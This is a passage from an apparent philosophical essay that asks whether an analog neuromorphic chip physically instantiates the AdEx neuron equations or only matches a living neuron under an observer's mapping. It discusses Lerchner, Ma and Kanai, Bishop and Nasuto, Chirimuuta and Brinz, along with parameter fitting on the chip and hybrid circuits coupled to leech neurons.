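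A steady current is even harder to arrange. To match a current that holds the membrane 12 millivolts above rest, a puck that starts at zero has to slow down and stop near the 0.69 metre mark, even though the ice is the same everywhere.

An engineer could build a machine that tracks the puck and moves it the right distance for each input. The puck and the machine together would integrate inputs as a membrane does. But the machine would have to supply the logarithm, and, like the siphon, it would be a real addition to the system.

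### Why so many flows look alike

The puck example is more general than it seems. A flow is the motion that a set of differential equations produces from every starting point. Mathematicians have proved that around any point where a smooth flow is not at rest, one can choose new coordinates, which are smooth functions of the old ones, so that everything nearby moves in the same direction at the same constant speed. Any two smooth flows with the same number of variables therefore look alike in such coordinates, within small enough regions where neither is at rest.

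In the new coordinates of a two-variable flow, one coordinate increases steadily and the other keeps its starting value. This is a continuous version of Chalmers's clock and dial. The AdEx neuron has two variables, so over a short stretch between spikes it looks like a puck crossing a table, as does any other smooth two-variable system that isn't at rest.

The theorem does not cover a membrane that stays at rest, because no position of the puck on the ice gives u = 0. It also leaves out the reset, where the voltage jumps.

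Still, a free choice of coordinates can alter even dimensionless numbers. The ratio of time constants is 15.4 in Brette and Gerstner's neuron and 4.3 in the Brian2 neuron, and no change of units could turn one into the other. But if one of two separate tanks has a time constant 15.4 times as long as the other's, and an observer reports the slower tank's depth raised to the power 3.58, the reported number decays with a time constant only 4.3 times as long as the faster tank's. No affine map could have changed this ratio.

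The trick again shows in how the reported number responds to inputs. A jug that raises the second tank from 1 to 2 centimetres adds about 11 to the number. The same jug adds about 39 when the level is already at 2 centimetres.

### Where the affine rule comes from

The case for the silicon neuron relied on affine maps, which follow from the requirement about inputs. Suppose that a given addition to x must produce the same addition to the mapped quantity f(x), whatever the value of x. Among continuous functions, only those of the form f(x) = kx + m satisfy this for additions of every size. So if fixed packets of charge are to have corresponding effects at all voltages in the chip and in the cell, the voltage rule has to be affine. Synapses that open a conductance have a weaker effect as V approaches the synapse's own voltage, and an affine map also preserves this.

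Chalmers considers ruling out strange mappings because they use "unnatural" states, but he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural ones. Lewis faced a similar difficulty when he limited analog representation to physically basic magnitudes. The case for the silicon neuron doesn't depend on drawing that line, because the rock and the puck fail whether or not exp(−x) is an unnatural quantity. The rock's mapping gives no reliable information about other starting states, and the puck's mapping stops holding when something pushes the puck.

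Someone chose these requirements. A person who allows every mapping may call the puck a leaky membrane, and no experiment will show that this is a misuse of words. But the choice affects only which question people ask. One such question is whether some affine map makes a circuit's voltage follow the equation for every starting voltage and every packet of charge within its working range. Whether or not anyone asks, the answer is yes for the chip, to within its measured errors, and no for the puck.

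One could still object that "the same input" is itself an interpretation, so a jump of 0.41 metres at the start and a jump of 0.86 metres further on could count as the same input. But the chip and the puck differ in what causes their inputs. On the chip, the same kind of pulse from another circuit changes the membrane voltage appropriately at every level, and nothing has to measure the voltage first. No single kind of cause makes the puck jump by the right lengths until someone builds the tracking machine.

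### Lerchner's clock

These requirements were meant to show which mappings fit a system, but Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, holds that any computational mapping already requires a conscious being. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), he mainly argues against the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. He reasons that if computation needs a conscious being to define it, it cannot be what produces consciousness in the first place.

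Lerchner separates two processes. Discretisation is physical, as when a transistor settles at 5 volts. Alphabetisation is treating that state as the symbol 1. He argues that only a "mapmaker" can do this, meaning an experiencing agent who groups many slightly different physical states under one symbol. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but it doesn't affect the computation if both voltages count as the same symbol. This is close to Searle's point about "same symbol", except that Lerchner's observer is a living organism with experiences of its own.

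Lerchner extends the claim to analog machines. A clock is made of gears and springs, and it tells the time only because someone maps the angles of its hands to times such as 3 p.m. He thinks fully analog neuromorphic chips would also depend on interpretation, because as soon as anyone identifies a pattern of charge as a "readout" or a "hidden state", a mapmaker has already interpreted it.

He is right about 3 p.m., but a clock also has features that don't depend on how anyone reads it. The minute hand goes round twelve times for each turn of the hour hand, and each hand turns at a constant speed. Someone could discover this without knowing what the numbers on the dial meant. In a silicon neuron, reporting 594 millivolts as −70.6 depends on a convention, as reading the hour hand's angle as three o'clock does. But the voltage returns to 594 millivolts at a rate proportional to the remaining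 distance, whatever convention is used to report it.

The membrane circuit preserves the difference between 2.0 and 2.1 volts because it does not sort voltages into discrete symbols. In the chip setting that matches Brette and Gerstner's neuron, a change of 0.1 volts alters the leak current by about 26 nanoamperes. This change corresponds to 10 millivolts in the cell, which can determine whether it fires.

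Lerchner's other example is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. People could read the series as a melody, as the same melody backwards or as a stream of share prices. Lerchner is right about the series, just as Putnam was right about the rock's trace. But the circuit also responds to inputs. If we read a decaying membrane voltage backwards, it climbs away from rest, and the leak equation no longer describes it.

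Lerchner's remark about readouts is correct, since a readout is meant for someone to read. It counts against calling the silicon neuron a computer, which most accounts of analog computation already said requires representation or use. But the claim that the voltage follows the equation doesn't involve a readout, so the remark doesn't count against it. Lerchner could even accept that claim on his own terms. He distinguishes simulating a process, by manipulating symbols, from instantiating it, by reproducing its intrinsic dynamics, and the chip's capacitor reproduces the dynamics of leaky integration. He also allows that a non-biological system could be conscious because of its physical constitution. On that view, the physical difference between an analog and a digital chip should matter more than his brief treatment of analog chips suggests.

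### Labels, partitions and grain

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) defend the view that if consciousness is computational, it depends on an organisation that a system has regardless of how anyone labels it. They answer Lerchner by separating three things an observer does. An observer may assign labels, as when someone calls a series of voltages a melody. An observer also has to choose a partition, which for Ma and Kanai includes the system's boundary, its variables and the interventions to consider. Finally, an observer sets the grain, or how finely a description distinguishes states.

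They concede that the observer chooses the labels, but they argue that partitions are theoretical choices that experiments can provide evidence against. Once someone has chosen a partition and a criterion for comparing grains, the system's own behaviour determines which grain is best.

On their analysis, Lerchner's argument treats choosing a partition as if it were assigning a label. But a partition can turn out to be wrong, whereas a label cannot, because two labellings of the same voltages lead to the same predictions about what an intervention will do.

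Suppose, for example, that someone describes the AdEx circuit by its membrane voltage alone and leaves out the adaptation capacitor. On two occasions the voltage and the input are the same, but on the second the neuron has just fired and its adaptation current is 7.1 nanoamperes higher. The voltage therefore rises about 2.9 millivolts per microsecond more slowly on the second occasion. A description that includes only the voltage cannot account for this difference, whatever label we give the voltage.

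The circuit's properties also help somewhat in choosing the grain, or how finely to divide its states. One millivolt on its 2.47-picofarad capacitor corresponds to about 15,000 electrons, and thermal fluctuations alone typically amount to about 600. Counting single electrons would therefore barely improve a prediction. Steps of 100 millivolts would be too coarse, because they could put 710 and 790 millivolts in one class, although 790 is almost at the soft threshold and 710 is more than four slopes below it. Ma and Kanai suggest formal measures for comparing grains, including effective information, which rates a description by how much one learns about the next state by setting the present one. They acknowledge that the best grain may depend on the measure, and that the choice of measure depends on one's theory of consciousness.

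They also set two conditions for a computational organisation that might matter to consciousness. It must not depend on labels, and it must involve several variables that constrain one another, as intervening on them would show. A bimetallic strip, which bends as it warms, meets only the first condition because it has just one relevant variable.

The tank fails this standard, and so does a silicon membrane with only a leak. The AdEx circuit passes because the membrane voltage drives adaptation and adaptation holds the voltage back. The analog computer's patch and the mass on a spring that slowly relaxes also pass. This doesn't count against Ma and Kanai's view, since they offer these as minimum conditions and say that even a small artificial network meets them without being a plausible candidate for consciousness. Meeting the conditions confirms that the silicon neuron's organisation does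 not depend on labels, but it doesn't distinguish the neuron from the spring.

Ma and Kanai's account has a gap, because its basic intervention, setting a variable to some value and letting the system run, cannot distinguish the puck from a membrane above rest. Defining u = exp(−x) relabels every position of the puck without changing its motion. Placing the puck at 0.69 metres sets u to a half, and u then decays exactly according to the leak equation. To exclude the puck, one has to compare the effects of the same physical cause at different positions. Ma and Kanai can include such causes among the interventions, but they count the choice of interventions as part of the partition, which they admit the system does not make for itself.

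### Who draws the boundary?

In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) defend Lerchner's conclusion. They argue that the physical facts alone do not settle how to divide a mechanism into states, where to draw its boundary or how to map it onto a computation, and that an observer makes these choices.

Bishop and Nasuto's simplest example is a logic gate that outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. The gate computes AND if 5 volts means "true", and OR if 0 volts does. They concede in a footnote that more complicated circuits allow fewer consistent readings, much as adding a comparator to an adder limited the ways to rename its numbers, but they maintain that the computation still depends on the chosen mapping.

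The AdEx neuron is harder to reinterpret than the gate, which fits both readings equally well. Inverting the chip's voltages would make the exponential term drive V downwards, so the circuit would no longer match a cell whose voltage rises sharply. Only the leak on its own can still be inverted, so Bishop and Nasuto's example does apply to a membrane with no threshold or exponential.

They also reply to Kanai's defence of intrinsic computational functionalism. They grant that the causal organisation of a physical system is intrinsic, and that voltages affect other voltages whether or not anyone describes them. But they object that "the right organisation" refers to a type, a class of systems that share certain features. Types are abstract, they say, so someone still has to determine which systems belong to the class.

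This seems to prove too much. Objects with a mass of one kilogram also form a class, but whether a stone belongs to it depends on the stone's mass. Similarly, a person has to become interested in leaky integration before calling a tank an example of it, but the rate at which the tank empties does not depend on that interest. Bishop and Nasuto's concession about voltages is nearly enough to show that the silicon neuron does not depend on an observer's interpretation.

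Their point about boundaries is stronger. The membrane circuit depends on control currents from elsewhere on the chip and on a power supply off the chip. The description changes depending on whether we include these, but the different descriptions don't contradict each other, since the equation can hold for the membrane circuit while the whole chip does many other things.

Heat is a harder case because one has to decide whether it counts as an input. Warming a transistor by ten degrees makes its exponential about 3% less steep unless other circuits compensate, whereas the same warming can make a nerve cell's ion channels open and close two or three times as fast. So if heat counts as an input, the chip and the cell respond differently to at least one input. They respond alike to electrical inputs within some range of temperatures, but nothing in either system determines that those are the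 inputs to compare. A physiologist who studies fever would have good reason to include heat. But the match under electrical inputs at a steady temperature would remain, and the physiologist could measure it.

Bishop and Nasuto also reply to Kanai that two systems can share a causal profile and still differ physically. They think consciousness depends on metabolism, by which an organism continually produces and maintains itself. A silicon neuron has no metabolism, but the AdEx equations don't describe metabolism, so its absence doesn't affect whether the chip follows them.

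## What a simplified silicon neuron shares with a real one

The AdEx equations leave out many things about a nerve cell, including its metabolism. Even a circuit that followed the equations perfectly would resemble a cell only in the respects they describe, which theorists chose. So the likeness between chip and cell may depend on the theorists' choices.

### What AdEx leaves out

AdEx treats a neuron as a single point with one voltage. A real neuron has dendrites, branching fibres that receive most of its inputs, and the voltage far out on a dendrite can differ considerably from the voltage at the cell body. In *The Brain Abstracted*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2024) adds that cortical dendrites produce their own spikes and that some researchers model these dendrites as miniature neural networks.

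AdEx also has no separate ion channels, the proteins that let particular ions cross the membrane. In a typical spike, sodium channels open and let positive charge into the cell. They then close, while potassium channels open and let positive charge out. AdEx models the rise with a single exponential term and the fall with an instant reset, so every spike ends at the same cut-off voltage. *An FPGA-Based Silicon Neuronal Network with Selectable Excitability Silicon Neurons* criticises two other reset models, including the leaky integrate-and-fire model, because fixing the peak makes it hard to show how a spike's shape depends on the stimulus.

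The equations contain no chemistry either. At most synapses, a spike causes the cell to release a chemical, and Chirimuuta reports that a synapse contains 2,000 to 3,000 kinds of protein. In AdEx, a synapse contributes only a current.

### How well AdEx predicts spikes

Despite these omissions, AdEx is good at predicting when a neuron will spike. In *Adaptive Exponential Integrate-and-Fire Model as an Effective Description of Neuronal Activity*, Brette and Gerstner (2005) compared it with a more detailed model that has separate ion conductances. They set AdEx's parameters by injecting pulses and ramps of current into the detailed model, as a physiologist might with a cell. They then gave both models the same randomly fluctuating synaptic input. AdEx predicted 96% of the detailed model's spikes to within 2 milliseconds. For a neuron firing 20 times a second, the same number of randomly timed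 spikes would match only about 8%.

This result shows that much of the detail in the larger model hardly affects spike times under that kind of input, but not that the larger model was right about cells. In *Predicting neuronal activity with simple models of the threshold type* (2007), Clopath, Jolivet and colleagues injected random currents into real pyramidal neurons, a common type of cortical cell, from rats. AdEx accurately predicted both the voltage below threshold and the timing of spikes. No model can predict every spike exactly, because a cell that receives the same current twice does not fire at exactly the same moments, but AdEx came reasonably close to the limit set by this variability.

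For the BrainScaleS-2 chip, this evidence is indirect. Clopath and colleagues compared the equations with cells, and Billaudelle and colleagues compared the chip with the equations, but neither group compared the chip with a cell.

### A silicon neuron with ion currents

The first well-known silicon neuron was more detailed than AdEx. Mahowald and Douglas (1991), in *A silicon neuron*, built an analog circuit that emulates the ion currents that produce spikes and control the pattern of firing. Models of this type descend from the work of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley on the squid's nerve fibre. A simple version has the form:

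C · dV/dt = −g_Na · (V − E_Na) − g_K · (V − E_K) − g_L · (V − E_L) + I

The sodium and potassium conductances, g_Na and g_K, change with voltage and time. When g_Na is high, V rises towards E_Na, which is well above zero. When g_K is high, V falls towards E_K, which is below the resting voltage. The equation therefore produces both the rise and fall of a spike without a reset.

Mahowald and Douglas explain that they could build such currents efficiently because similar physics governs conduction in silicon devices and in biological membranes. An ion channel's gate carries electric charge, so the membrane voltage changes how much energy it takes to open. While few channels are open, the number of open channels grows exponentially with the voltage, as the current through a transistor does below its switching point.

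The exponential is steeper in the neuron than in the transistor. In the squid's nerve fibre, sodium conductance grows 2.7-fold for roughly every 4 millivolts, because several charges move together when a channel opens. A typical transistor needs about 35 millivolts for the same growth, so a circuit that uses these transistors directly works best with voltages around ten times those of a cell.

The published traces fit this estimate. They show the chip and a neocortical neuron responding to current injected into the cell body, with a scale bar of 1 volt for the chip and 100 millivolts for the cell. The properties of transistors probably influenced this tenfold difference, so the scale was not a free choice. Time needed no conversion because the chip runs at the speed of a real neuron.

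According to *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, the chip responded with the same spiking pattern as the neocortical neuron. Two similar traces are weaker evidence than a count of spikes within 2 milliseconds, but this comparison was between a chip and a living cell, with no model in between.

More detailed neuron circuits take up more space on a chip. The technical report *Silicon Neuron* describes a circuit with eight synaptic inputs, based on an ion-current model of this kind. The circuit measured about 330 micrometres on each side, giving it 42 times the area of a BrainScaleS-2 neuron, though older manufacturing accounts for much of the difference.

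### Circuits fitted to particular cells

In *Optimal solid state neurons* (2019), Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues went further by fitting analog circuits to particular types of cell. These were neurons from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and respiratory neurons, which help control breathing. The work had a medical aim, because an implant that replaces damaged neurons has to respond to raw nerve signals as those neurons would.

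The researchers started with recordings from cells and used data assimilation, a method also common in weather forecasting, to adjust a model's unknown parameters until the model tracked the measurements. This gave them parameters for each type of ion channel, which they set in the corresponding part of the circuit. They reported that the circuits responded almost identically to the cells under a wide range of injected currents.

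Of the three designs, this one is the most likely to resemble a real neuron, because Abu-Hassan and colleagues used recordings from cells to set its individual channels. But a circuit can respond correctly to injected current even if some of its channels are wrong, since too much current through one channel can compensate for too little through another. Checking the channels would require changing them one at a time.

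Physiologists can block a neuron's sodium channels with the drug tetrodotoxin, and most neurons then stop spiking. In a circuit with a separate sodium current, an engineer can turn that current off with the same result. The closest equivalent in an AdEx circuit is switching off the exponential term, as Schmitt and colleagues did, but a strong enough input will still push the voltage over the cut-off and produce a spike.

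The table extends the comparison to other changes:

| Change to the cell | AdEx circuit | Circuit with separate ion currents |
|---|---|---|
| Inject current at the cell body | Inject a scaled current | Inject a scaled current |
| Block the sodium channels | No good counterpart | Turn off the sodium current |
| Block a slow potassium channel | Weaken adaptation | Turn off that current, if the circuit has it |
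| Excite the far end of a dendrite | None with a single voltage | None with a single voltage |
| Add dopamine | Someone has to change the settings | Someone has to change the settings |

A more detailed circuit therefore matches the cell under more kinds of change. Whether it does so is something an experimenter can find out.

### What the circuit has that AdEx lacks

The BrainScaleS-2 neuron also has features that are not in the AdEx equations. Its amplifiers saturate, so the exponential current stops growing at high voltages. At voltages well below the soft threshold, part of the exponential circuit shuts down, whereas in the equation a tiny current always remains.

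The neurons also differ from one another. When Billaudelle and colleagues set the membrane time constant to its maximum, it averaged 915 microseconds across 128 neurons, with a spread of 140 microseconds. Calibration can set the neurons to the same value only if all of them can reach it.

At least one of these departures makes the chip more like a cell. In AdEx, only the cut-off stops the exponential current from growing without limit. A real membrane has a finite number of sodium channels, and the current through them shrinks as V approaches E_Na, so the current has a ceiling. The chip's current also has a ceiling, though for a different reason and at a different level. Because AdEx, the model used to compare the chip and the cell, leaves out this ceiling, the likeness cannot come from the model.

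### Searching for settings that match a target

Two studies show how closely engineers can match a BrainScaleS-2 neuron to a target recording. Huhle and colleagues (2024) searched for the values of four settings, and Kaiser, Müller and Schemmel (2026) searched for seven in *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*. Each of the seven settings can take 1,023 values, giving about 10²¹ combinations.

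When Kaiser and colleagues chose settings at random, about 98% of the runs were useless for this purpose because they produced either no spikes or more than 40 in a 1.6-millisecond recording. They therefore trained a program to predict which settings would produce a moderate number of spikes, and used it to collect 600,000 recordings. They then trained a neural network on these recordings to estimate which settings could have produced a given one.

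The network's estimates covered a range of settings, which was especially broad for b, the increase in adaptation after each spike. The estimates for the slope Δ_T and the soft threshold V_T were strongly correlated, so a change in one could partly make up for a change in the other.

The AdEx equation helps explain this. Without adaptation, the smallest steady current that makes the neuron fire is g_L · (V_T − E_L − Δ_T). In the chip setting that matches Brette and Gerstner's neuron, the voltage in brackets is 796 − 594 − 20, or 182 millivolts. Raising V_T to 806 and Δ_T to 30 leaves it at 182, so the neuron would start to fire at the same current, but its spikes would begin less sharply.

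The trade-off involving b that Huhle and colleagues found comes from the circuit instead. Turning down the amplifier that serves both the adaptation capacitor and the membrane makes adaptation fade more slowly but also weakens it. A larger b restores some of the lost strength.

Many settings roughly fit a recording, but some fit better than others. Kaiser and colleagues ran the neuron with 1,000 settings drawn from the estimate for one target. The results varied considerably more than they did across repeated runs with a single setting. Some of this spread may come from the method, since the estimates showed signs of bias.

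Even runs with the same settings can differ in the number of spikes. In one case the target recording had one spike, but 4 out of 100 repeats with the same settings had none. In another the target had two spikes, and 24 out of 100 repeats had only one. Because the circuit's output varies in this way, no search could match such a target every time.

The best match also depends on how one measures closeness. Kaiser and colleagues trained one network on hand-picked features, such as the firing rate and the time to the first spike, and another on the whole voltage recording. For their main example, the first network gave settings that produced about the right number of spikes but the wrong voltage between them. The second followed the voltage more closely, but for another target it gave a setting that failed to reproduce the target's only spike.

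Both studies used recordings from the chip itself as targets, so an exact setting always existed. The chip might have no setting that exactly matches a recording from a cell. Kaiser and colleagues plan to try such recordings next.

### Sharing only part of a neuron's dynamics

The evidence so far supports a partial likeness between the chip and a cell. A partial likeness need not depend on interpretation. A wooden plank and a steel beam both bend in proportion to a small load, but under a large one the plank cracks and the beam doesn't. The wood and the steel determine where their likeness ends.

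The same applies to neurons. If everyone disappeared, a pyramidal cell that received a fluctuating current would still spike at certain times, and a suitably calibrated chip that received a scaled version of the current would spike at roughly the corresponding times. The cell's voltage would reflect the combined effect of all its channels, although AdEx does not represent them separately. The details that theorists leave out of an equation do not change how closely the cell and the chip agree.

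Chirimuuta (2026) warns in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* that a cell does not necessarily implement a formal system just because we can describe it abstractly by omitting most of its details. A formal system is a mathematical structure that could exist in any material. She thinks many people who call the brain a computer make this mistake, and the argument above could encourage it.

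Her warning is fair, but the case for the silicon neuron requires only that AdEx describe both the cell and the chip to a known accuracy. AdEx doesn't have to be written into the cell, and other equations might fit the cell just as well.

Chirimuuta disputes the idea that a machine made of very different material could do everything a brain does. She argues that establishing this would require a formal description that accounts for all the brain's known abilities and that engineers could feasibly implement in the other material. Current network models, including those with spiking neurons, are feasible to implement but do not account for all these abilities. For example, they leave out the chemistry that affects learning, and they learn at very different rates from animals. By this standard, a silicon neuron is not a replacement for a cell, even if it matches some of the cell's electrical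 behaviour very well.

### Duplication relative to a model

A harder objection is that someone has to choose the model used to compare the chip with the cell. *Microfluidic Neurons, a New Way in Neuromorphic Engineering?* describes choosing a model as the first step in designing an artificial neuron and gives two criteria: the family of neurons the model can reproduce and the number of equations. The second has more to do with the engineers' resources than with the cell. If engineers choose AdEx because it has only two equations to build, the chip's likeness to the cell may seem to reflect those resources.

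*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* accepts that likeness depends on a model and builds this into its definition of a duplicate. For Brinz, a model consists of equations together with an interpretation, which specifies what the variables measure and what processes the equations describe. A system duplicates a target, relative to a model of the target, if it meets three conditions:

1. Its measurable properties have the same structure as the model's variables.
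2. They are the kinds of property that the model specifies.
3. The processes that change them are the kinds that the model specifies.

Brinz illustrates the definition with a model of forest fires. Students could put candles on a chessboard and light or remove them by hand according to the model's rules. The candles really burn, but the fire does not spread by itself, so the third condition fails. If the students use closely spaced matches instead, each match lights its neighbours, and the board duplicates a forest fire relative to that model. This is true even if a student is only playing with the matches and has never heard of the model.

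That last detail matters for Searle's argument because duplication depends on a model but does not require anyone to use the model or even know it.

Brinz also considers the objection that, on this definition, Germany would duplicate Portugal whenever both had a forest fire. He answers that the model describes the fires, not the countries. Similarly, AdEx describes a neuron's voltage and spikes, so an AdEx circuit could duplicate at most those aspects of a cell.

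### Which processes does the model specify?

The third condition is difficult to apply to AdEx because the equations are the same whether the exponential term describes sodium ions entering through channels or any electric current that grows exponentially with voltage. A transistor cannot meet the condition on the first reading, but it can on the second, at least until it saturates.

The same difficulty affects Brinz's criteria for a duplicate of the brain. He derives them from a 2008 model by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman, which has a million neurons and half a billion synapses. A duplicate would need:

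- vast numbers of parts with the electrical properties of neurons, and others with the properties of synapses
- spikes in the neuron-like parts
- dynamics based on the transport of ions
- synapses that respond to dopamine and enzymes
- both short-term and long-term changes in the strength of synapses
- the right connections between the parts

Brinz thinks existing devices meet each criterion separately, except possibly the last, but that none comes close to meeting them all. All three silicon neurons described above spike, but they fail the ion criterion because electrons and holes carry the current in silicon. The ion criterion therefore does not distinguish Abu-Hassan and colleagues' fitted circuits from an AdEx neuron, although the circuits resemble cells in more ways.

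Izhikevich and Edelman called their model phenomenological, meaning it deliberately avoids proposing particular causal processes. Brinz adds a criterion about ion transport because Izhikevich had presented the neuron equations as an efficient version of Hodgkin and Huxley's. This reading is reasonable, but the criterion comes from it and not from the equations. Someone who read the model as describing only currents and voltages would drop the criterion.

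In this respect, whether a chip counts as a duplicate depends on how people interpret the model. Once that is settled, interpreting the chip differently cannot change whether it counts as one.

### How close is close enough?

No chip or cell fits a model exactly, so Brinz adds a margin of error, an idea he takes from the philosopher Michael Weisberg. The measurements on a duplicate must fall within this margin of those on the target. The same standards that determine whether the model is accurate enough also set the margin.

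This clause creates a problem for the way Brinz connects the chip to the cell. He argues that if both have exactly the same structure as the model, they have the same structure as each other. This is true of exact matches, but when matches are approximate, the errors can add up. If a cell spikes 2 milliseconds earlier than the model predicts and the chip, after conversion, spikes 2 milliseconds later, the cell and chip are 4 milliseconds apart. Engineers can use the model to design the chip, but the final test should compare the chip directly with the cell.

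Someone also has to set the margin, though the cell's own variability offers some guidance. If a cell's spikes vary by a millisecond when it receives the same current again, it makes little sense to demand that the chip match them to a tenth of a millisecond. Clopath and colleagues similarly judged AdEx against the limit set by the cells' reliability. A looser margin may still be enough for some purposes.

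The word "duplicate" therefore works somewhat like "tall". People decide how many centimetres make someone tall, but their decision doesn't change anyone's height. Similarly, the margin people choose determines whether a chip counts as a duplicate, but doesn't change how far its spikes are from the cell's.

### Relevant to whom?

Chirimuuta writes that when people call some details relevant and others irrelevant, we must always ask "to whom?" and "for what purposes?" In her example, someone making a daisy chain can ignore the differences between types of grass in a lawn, but the groundskeeper of a sports stadium cannot. Brinz quotes her question to support his view that duplication depends on a model.

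Which features a silicon neuron should share with a real one depends on the user's purpose. An engineer who wants a network to react at the right moment may care only about spike times. A pharmacologist who studies sodium channels needs a circuit with a separate sodium current, and someone who studies learning needs to include at least some effects of chemistry. They can choose different models without any of them being wrong about the chip.

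But the choice of model only determines which likeness to look for, and that likeness may be absent. Choosing AdEx did not make the Brian2 neuron match Brette and Gerstner's, and 98% of Kaiser and colleagues' random settings still gave too few or too many spikes. If the choice created the likeness, there would be much less to find out by experiment.

Different choices of model are also compatible. Brinz compares two artificial hearts. One is mechanical, made of metals and ceramics, and can pump blood but has the wrong anatomy. Researchers printed the other from human tissue, so it has the right kinds of cell, but it cannot work as a heart. Each duplicates a real heart relative to a different model. A surgeon and an anatomist could disagree about which is the better duplicate and still agree on every measurement of both.

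The choice of model can still make a likeness seem more important than it is. A match on the leak alone is weak evidence that a circuit resembles a neuron, since the tank of water leaks too. AdEx requires a closer match, and a circuit with separate ion currents requires an even closer one.

Chirimuuta might object that even "voltage" and "spike time" are abstractions, since every concept ignores some differences between the things it covers. But this objection, like Bishop and Nasuto's point about types, also applies to a stone's mass, so it would imply that no property anyone could describe is intrinsic.

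## Silicon neurons connected to living cells

To compare a chip with a cell, people can apply the scaling convention on paper. But a living neuron that receives the chip's output responds only to the current that enters it, so someone has to build the conversion into the equipment. Hybrid circuits, in which artificial and living neurons act on each other, therefore test whether the convention is only a way of reporting numbers.

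### From the cell to the chip and back

Suppose a silicon neuron runs at a cell's speed but with voltages ten times as large, as Mahowald and Douglas's does. An experimenter who wants it and a living cell to inhibit each other can connect them in a loop:

1. An electrode inside the cell records its membrane voltage.
2. An amplifier multiplies the voltage by ten and adds an offset to bring it into the chip's range.
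3. The amplified voltage controls an artificial synapse onto the silicon neuron. When the cell spikes, this synapse pulls the silicon neuron's voltage down.
4. The silicon neuron's voltage controls a second artificial synapse, which sets a current for the cell.
5. An electrode passes that current into or out of the cell, the cell's voltage changes, and the loop continues.

The current in step 4 is

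I = g · s · (V − E)

where V is the cell's voltage, E is the voltage towards which the synapse pulls it, g is the synapse's full conductance, and s is the fraction of it that is open. In *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation*, the value that s approaches depends on the other neuron's voltage only through the ratio (V_other − V_th)/V_slope. V_th is the synapse's threshold, and V_slope sets how sharply it opens.

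For example, a cell might rest at −50 millivolts with a leak conductance of 30 nanosiemens and have an inhibitory synapse with a conductance g of 10 nanosiemens and a reversal potential E of −80 millivolts. When the synapse opens fully, it initially draws 0.3 nanoamperes out of the cell, which then settles at −57.5 millivolts. If the output stage has twice the intended gain, the cell settles at −62 millivolts instead.

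A wrong gain on the input side can do more damage. A spike that rises 80 millivolts above rest reaches the chip as 800 millivolts with a gain of ten, but as only 400 millivolts with a gain of five. If the synapse needs 500 millivolts to open, the cell no longer inhibits the silicon neuron at the lower gain.

Living cells can be very sensitive to currents of this size. *The dynamic clamp comes of age*, by Prinz, Abbott and Marder, reviews a technique that repeatedly measures a cell's voltage, calculates the current that some ion channel or synapse would carry at that voltage, and injects it. One example is a neuron that helps time the leech's heartbeat. It normally fires in bursts, but piercing it with an electrode creates a leak that suppresses them. When experimenters used the dynamic clamp to cancel 6 nanosiemens of leak, the bursts returned. At −50 millivolts, this takes a current of only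 0.3 nanoamperes.

### A leech neuron with a silicon partner

The leech's heartbeat network contains pairs of neurons that inhibit each other. While one fires a burst, the other stays silent, and then they switch roles. Physiologists call such a pair a half-centre oscillator.

*Development of Hybrid Systems* (Simoni and Cymbalyuk, 2000) describes a silicon neuron based on a mathematical model of one of these cells. Its timing and ionic currents behaved much like the living cell's, and Simoni and Cymbalyuk say this similarity made it possible to connect the two by dynamic clamp.

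In *Control of bursting activity with an intrinsic current*, Sorensen, DeWeerth and colleagues (2003) replaced one neuron of a natural pair with a model neuron running in real time. The hybrid pair produced alternating bursts very similar to those of the natural pair. The researchers then varied the strength of a current that flows into a neuron when its voltage is low, and so helps it recover from inhibition. Varying it in the model neuron and, by dynamic clamp, in the living one gave similar results. In *Using a Hybrid Neural System to Reveal Regulation of Neuronal Network Activity*, Sorensen, DeWeerth and colleagues (2004) found that a silicon neuron with Hodgkin-Huxley-type currents could replace the living cell.

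Connecting a silicon neuron to a living one is a harder test than comparing separate recordings of the two. Each neuron's next burst depends on what the other has just done, so an error in one soon disturbs both.

The connection was less purely analog than the silicon neuron. Prinz and colleagues explain that analog circuits can turn a conductance and a voltage into a current almost instantly, but a digital computer has to supply the conductance whenever it changes. A dynamic-clamp synapse therefore usually relies partly on digital calculation, even if the neuron at one end is analog.

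### What the gain settles

These experiments suggest an argument against the view that the scale is merely conventional. A factor of ten and a factor of five can be two ways to report the same chip on paper, but in a hybrid circuit they are two amplifiers with different effects on a cell. Similarly, a traveller may state voltages in any unit, but a 110-volt hair dryer will burn out in a 230-volt socket without a transformer, whose ratio is physically set by its windings.

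The argument is correct but incomplete, because the cell constrains only the product of the synaptic conductance and the output gain. A 20-nanosiemens synapse with the correct gain also brings the cell to −62 millivolts, as the 10-nanosiemens synapse did with twice the correct gain. The experimenter can't tell from the cell which of the two values is wrong.

The chip's own voltages are even less constrained. An engineer could double all of them, along with V_th and V_slope in the synapse that reads them, and the ratio that controls s would stay the same, so the cell would receive the same current. On the input side, the engineer would only need an amplifier with twice the gain. The connection to the cell therefore requires only that the amplifiers and the chip use the same scale, whether that is a factor of ten or twenty.

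Calling a gain "wrong" also assumes some standard. In the leech, the living pair's rhythm before the replacement provides a measurable one. But living tissue can change. Prinz and Marder, in *Coupling a model neuron to a rhythmic biological circuit*, added a model neuron to a lobster circuit and slowed its rhythm. Over the following hours, the biological part raised its frequency in response. A gain that initially reproduces the natural rhythm might therefore need adjusting hours later.

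Connecting the silicon neuron to a living cell therefore strengthens the case for it less than it first appears to. The chip's settings and the cell's properties already determined the conversion between the two. The amplifier applies that conversion, and the cell's behaviour shows whether it fits.

### No amplifier for time

An amplifier can convert a chip's voltages to a cell's range, but no component can do the same for time. If a chip runs a thousand times too fast, an engineer can record its output and play it back slowly, but this doesn't work in a closed loop, where the cell has to receive each response while it is still relevant. The chip in a hybrid circuit therefore has to run at the cell's speed, with a time conversion factor of one.

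The BrainScaleS-2 neuron does not meet this requirement. When set to match Brette and Gerstner's neuron, it has a membrane time constant of 9.37 microseconds. A one-millisecond spike from a living cell would last more than a hundred of these time constants, so the chip would respond to it as a cell responds to a steady current lasting a second.

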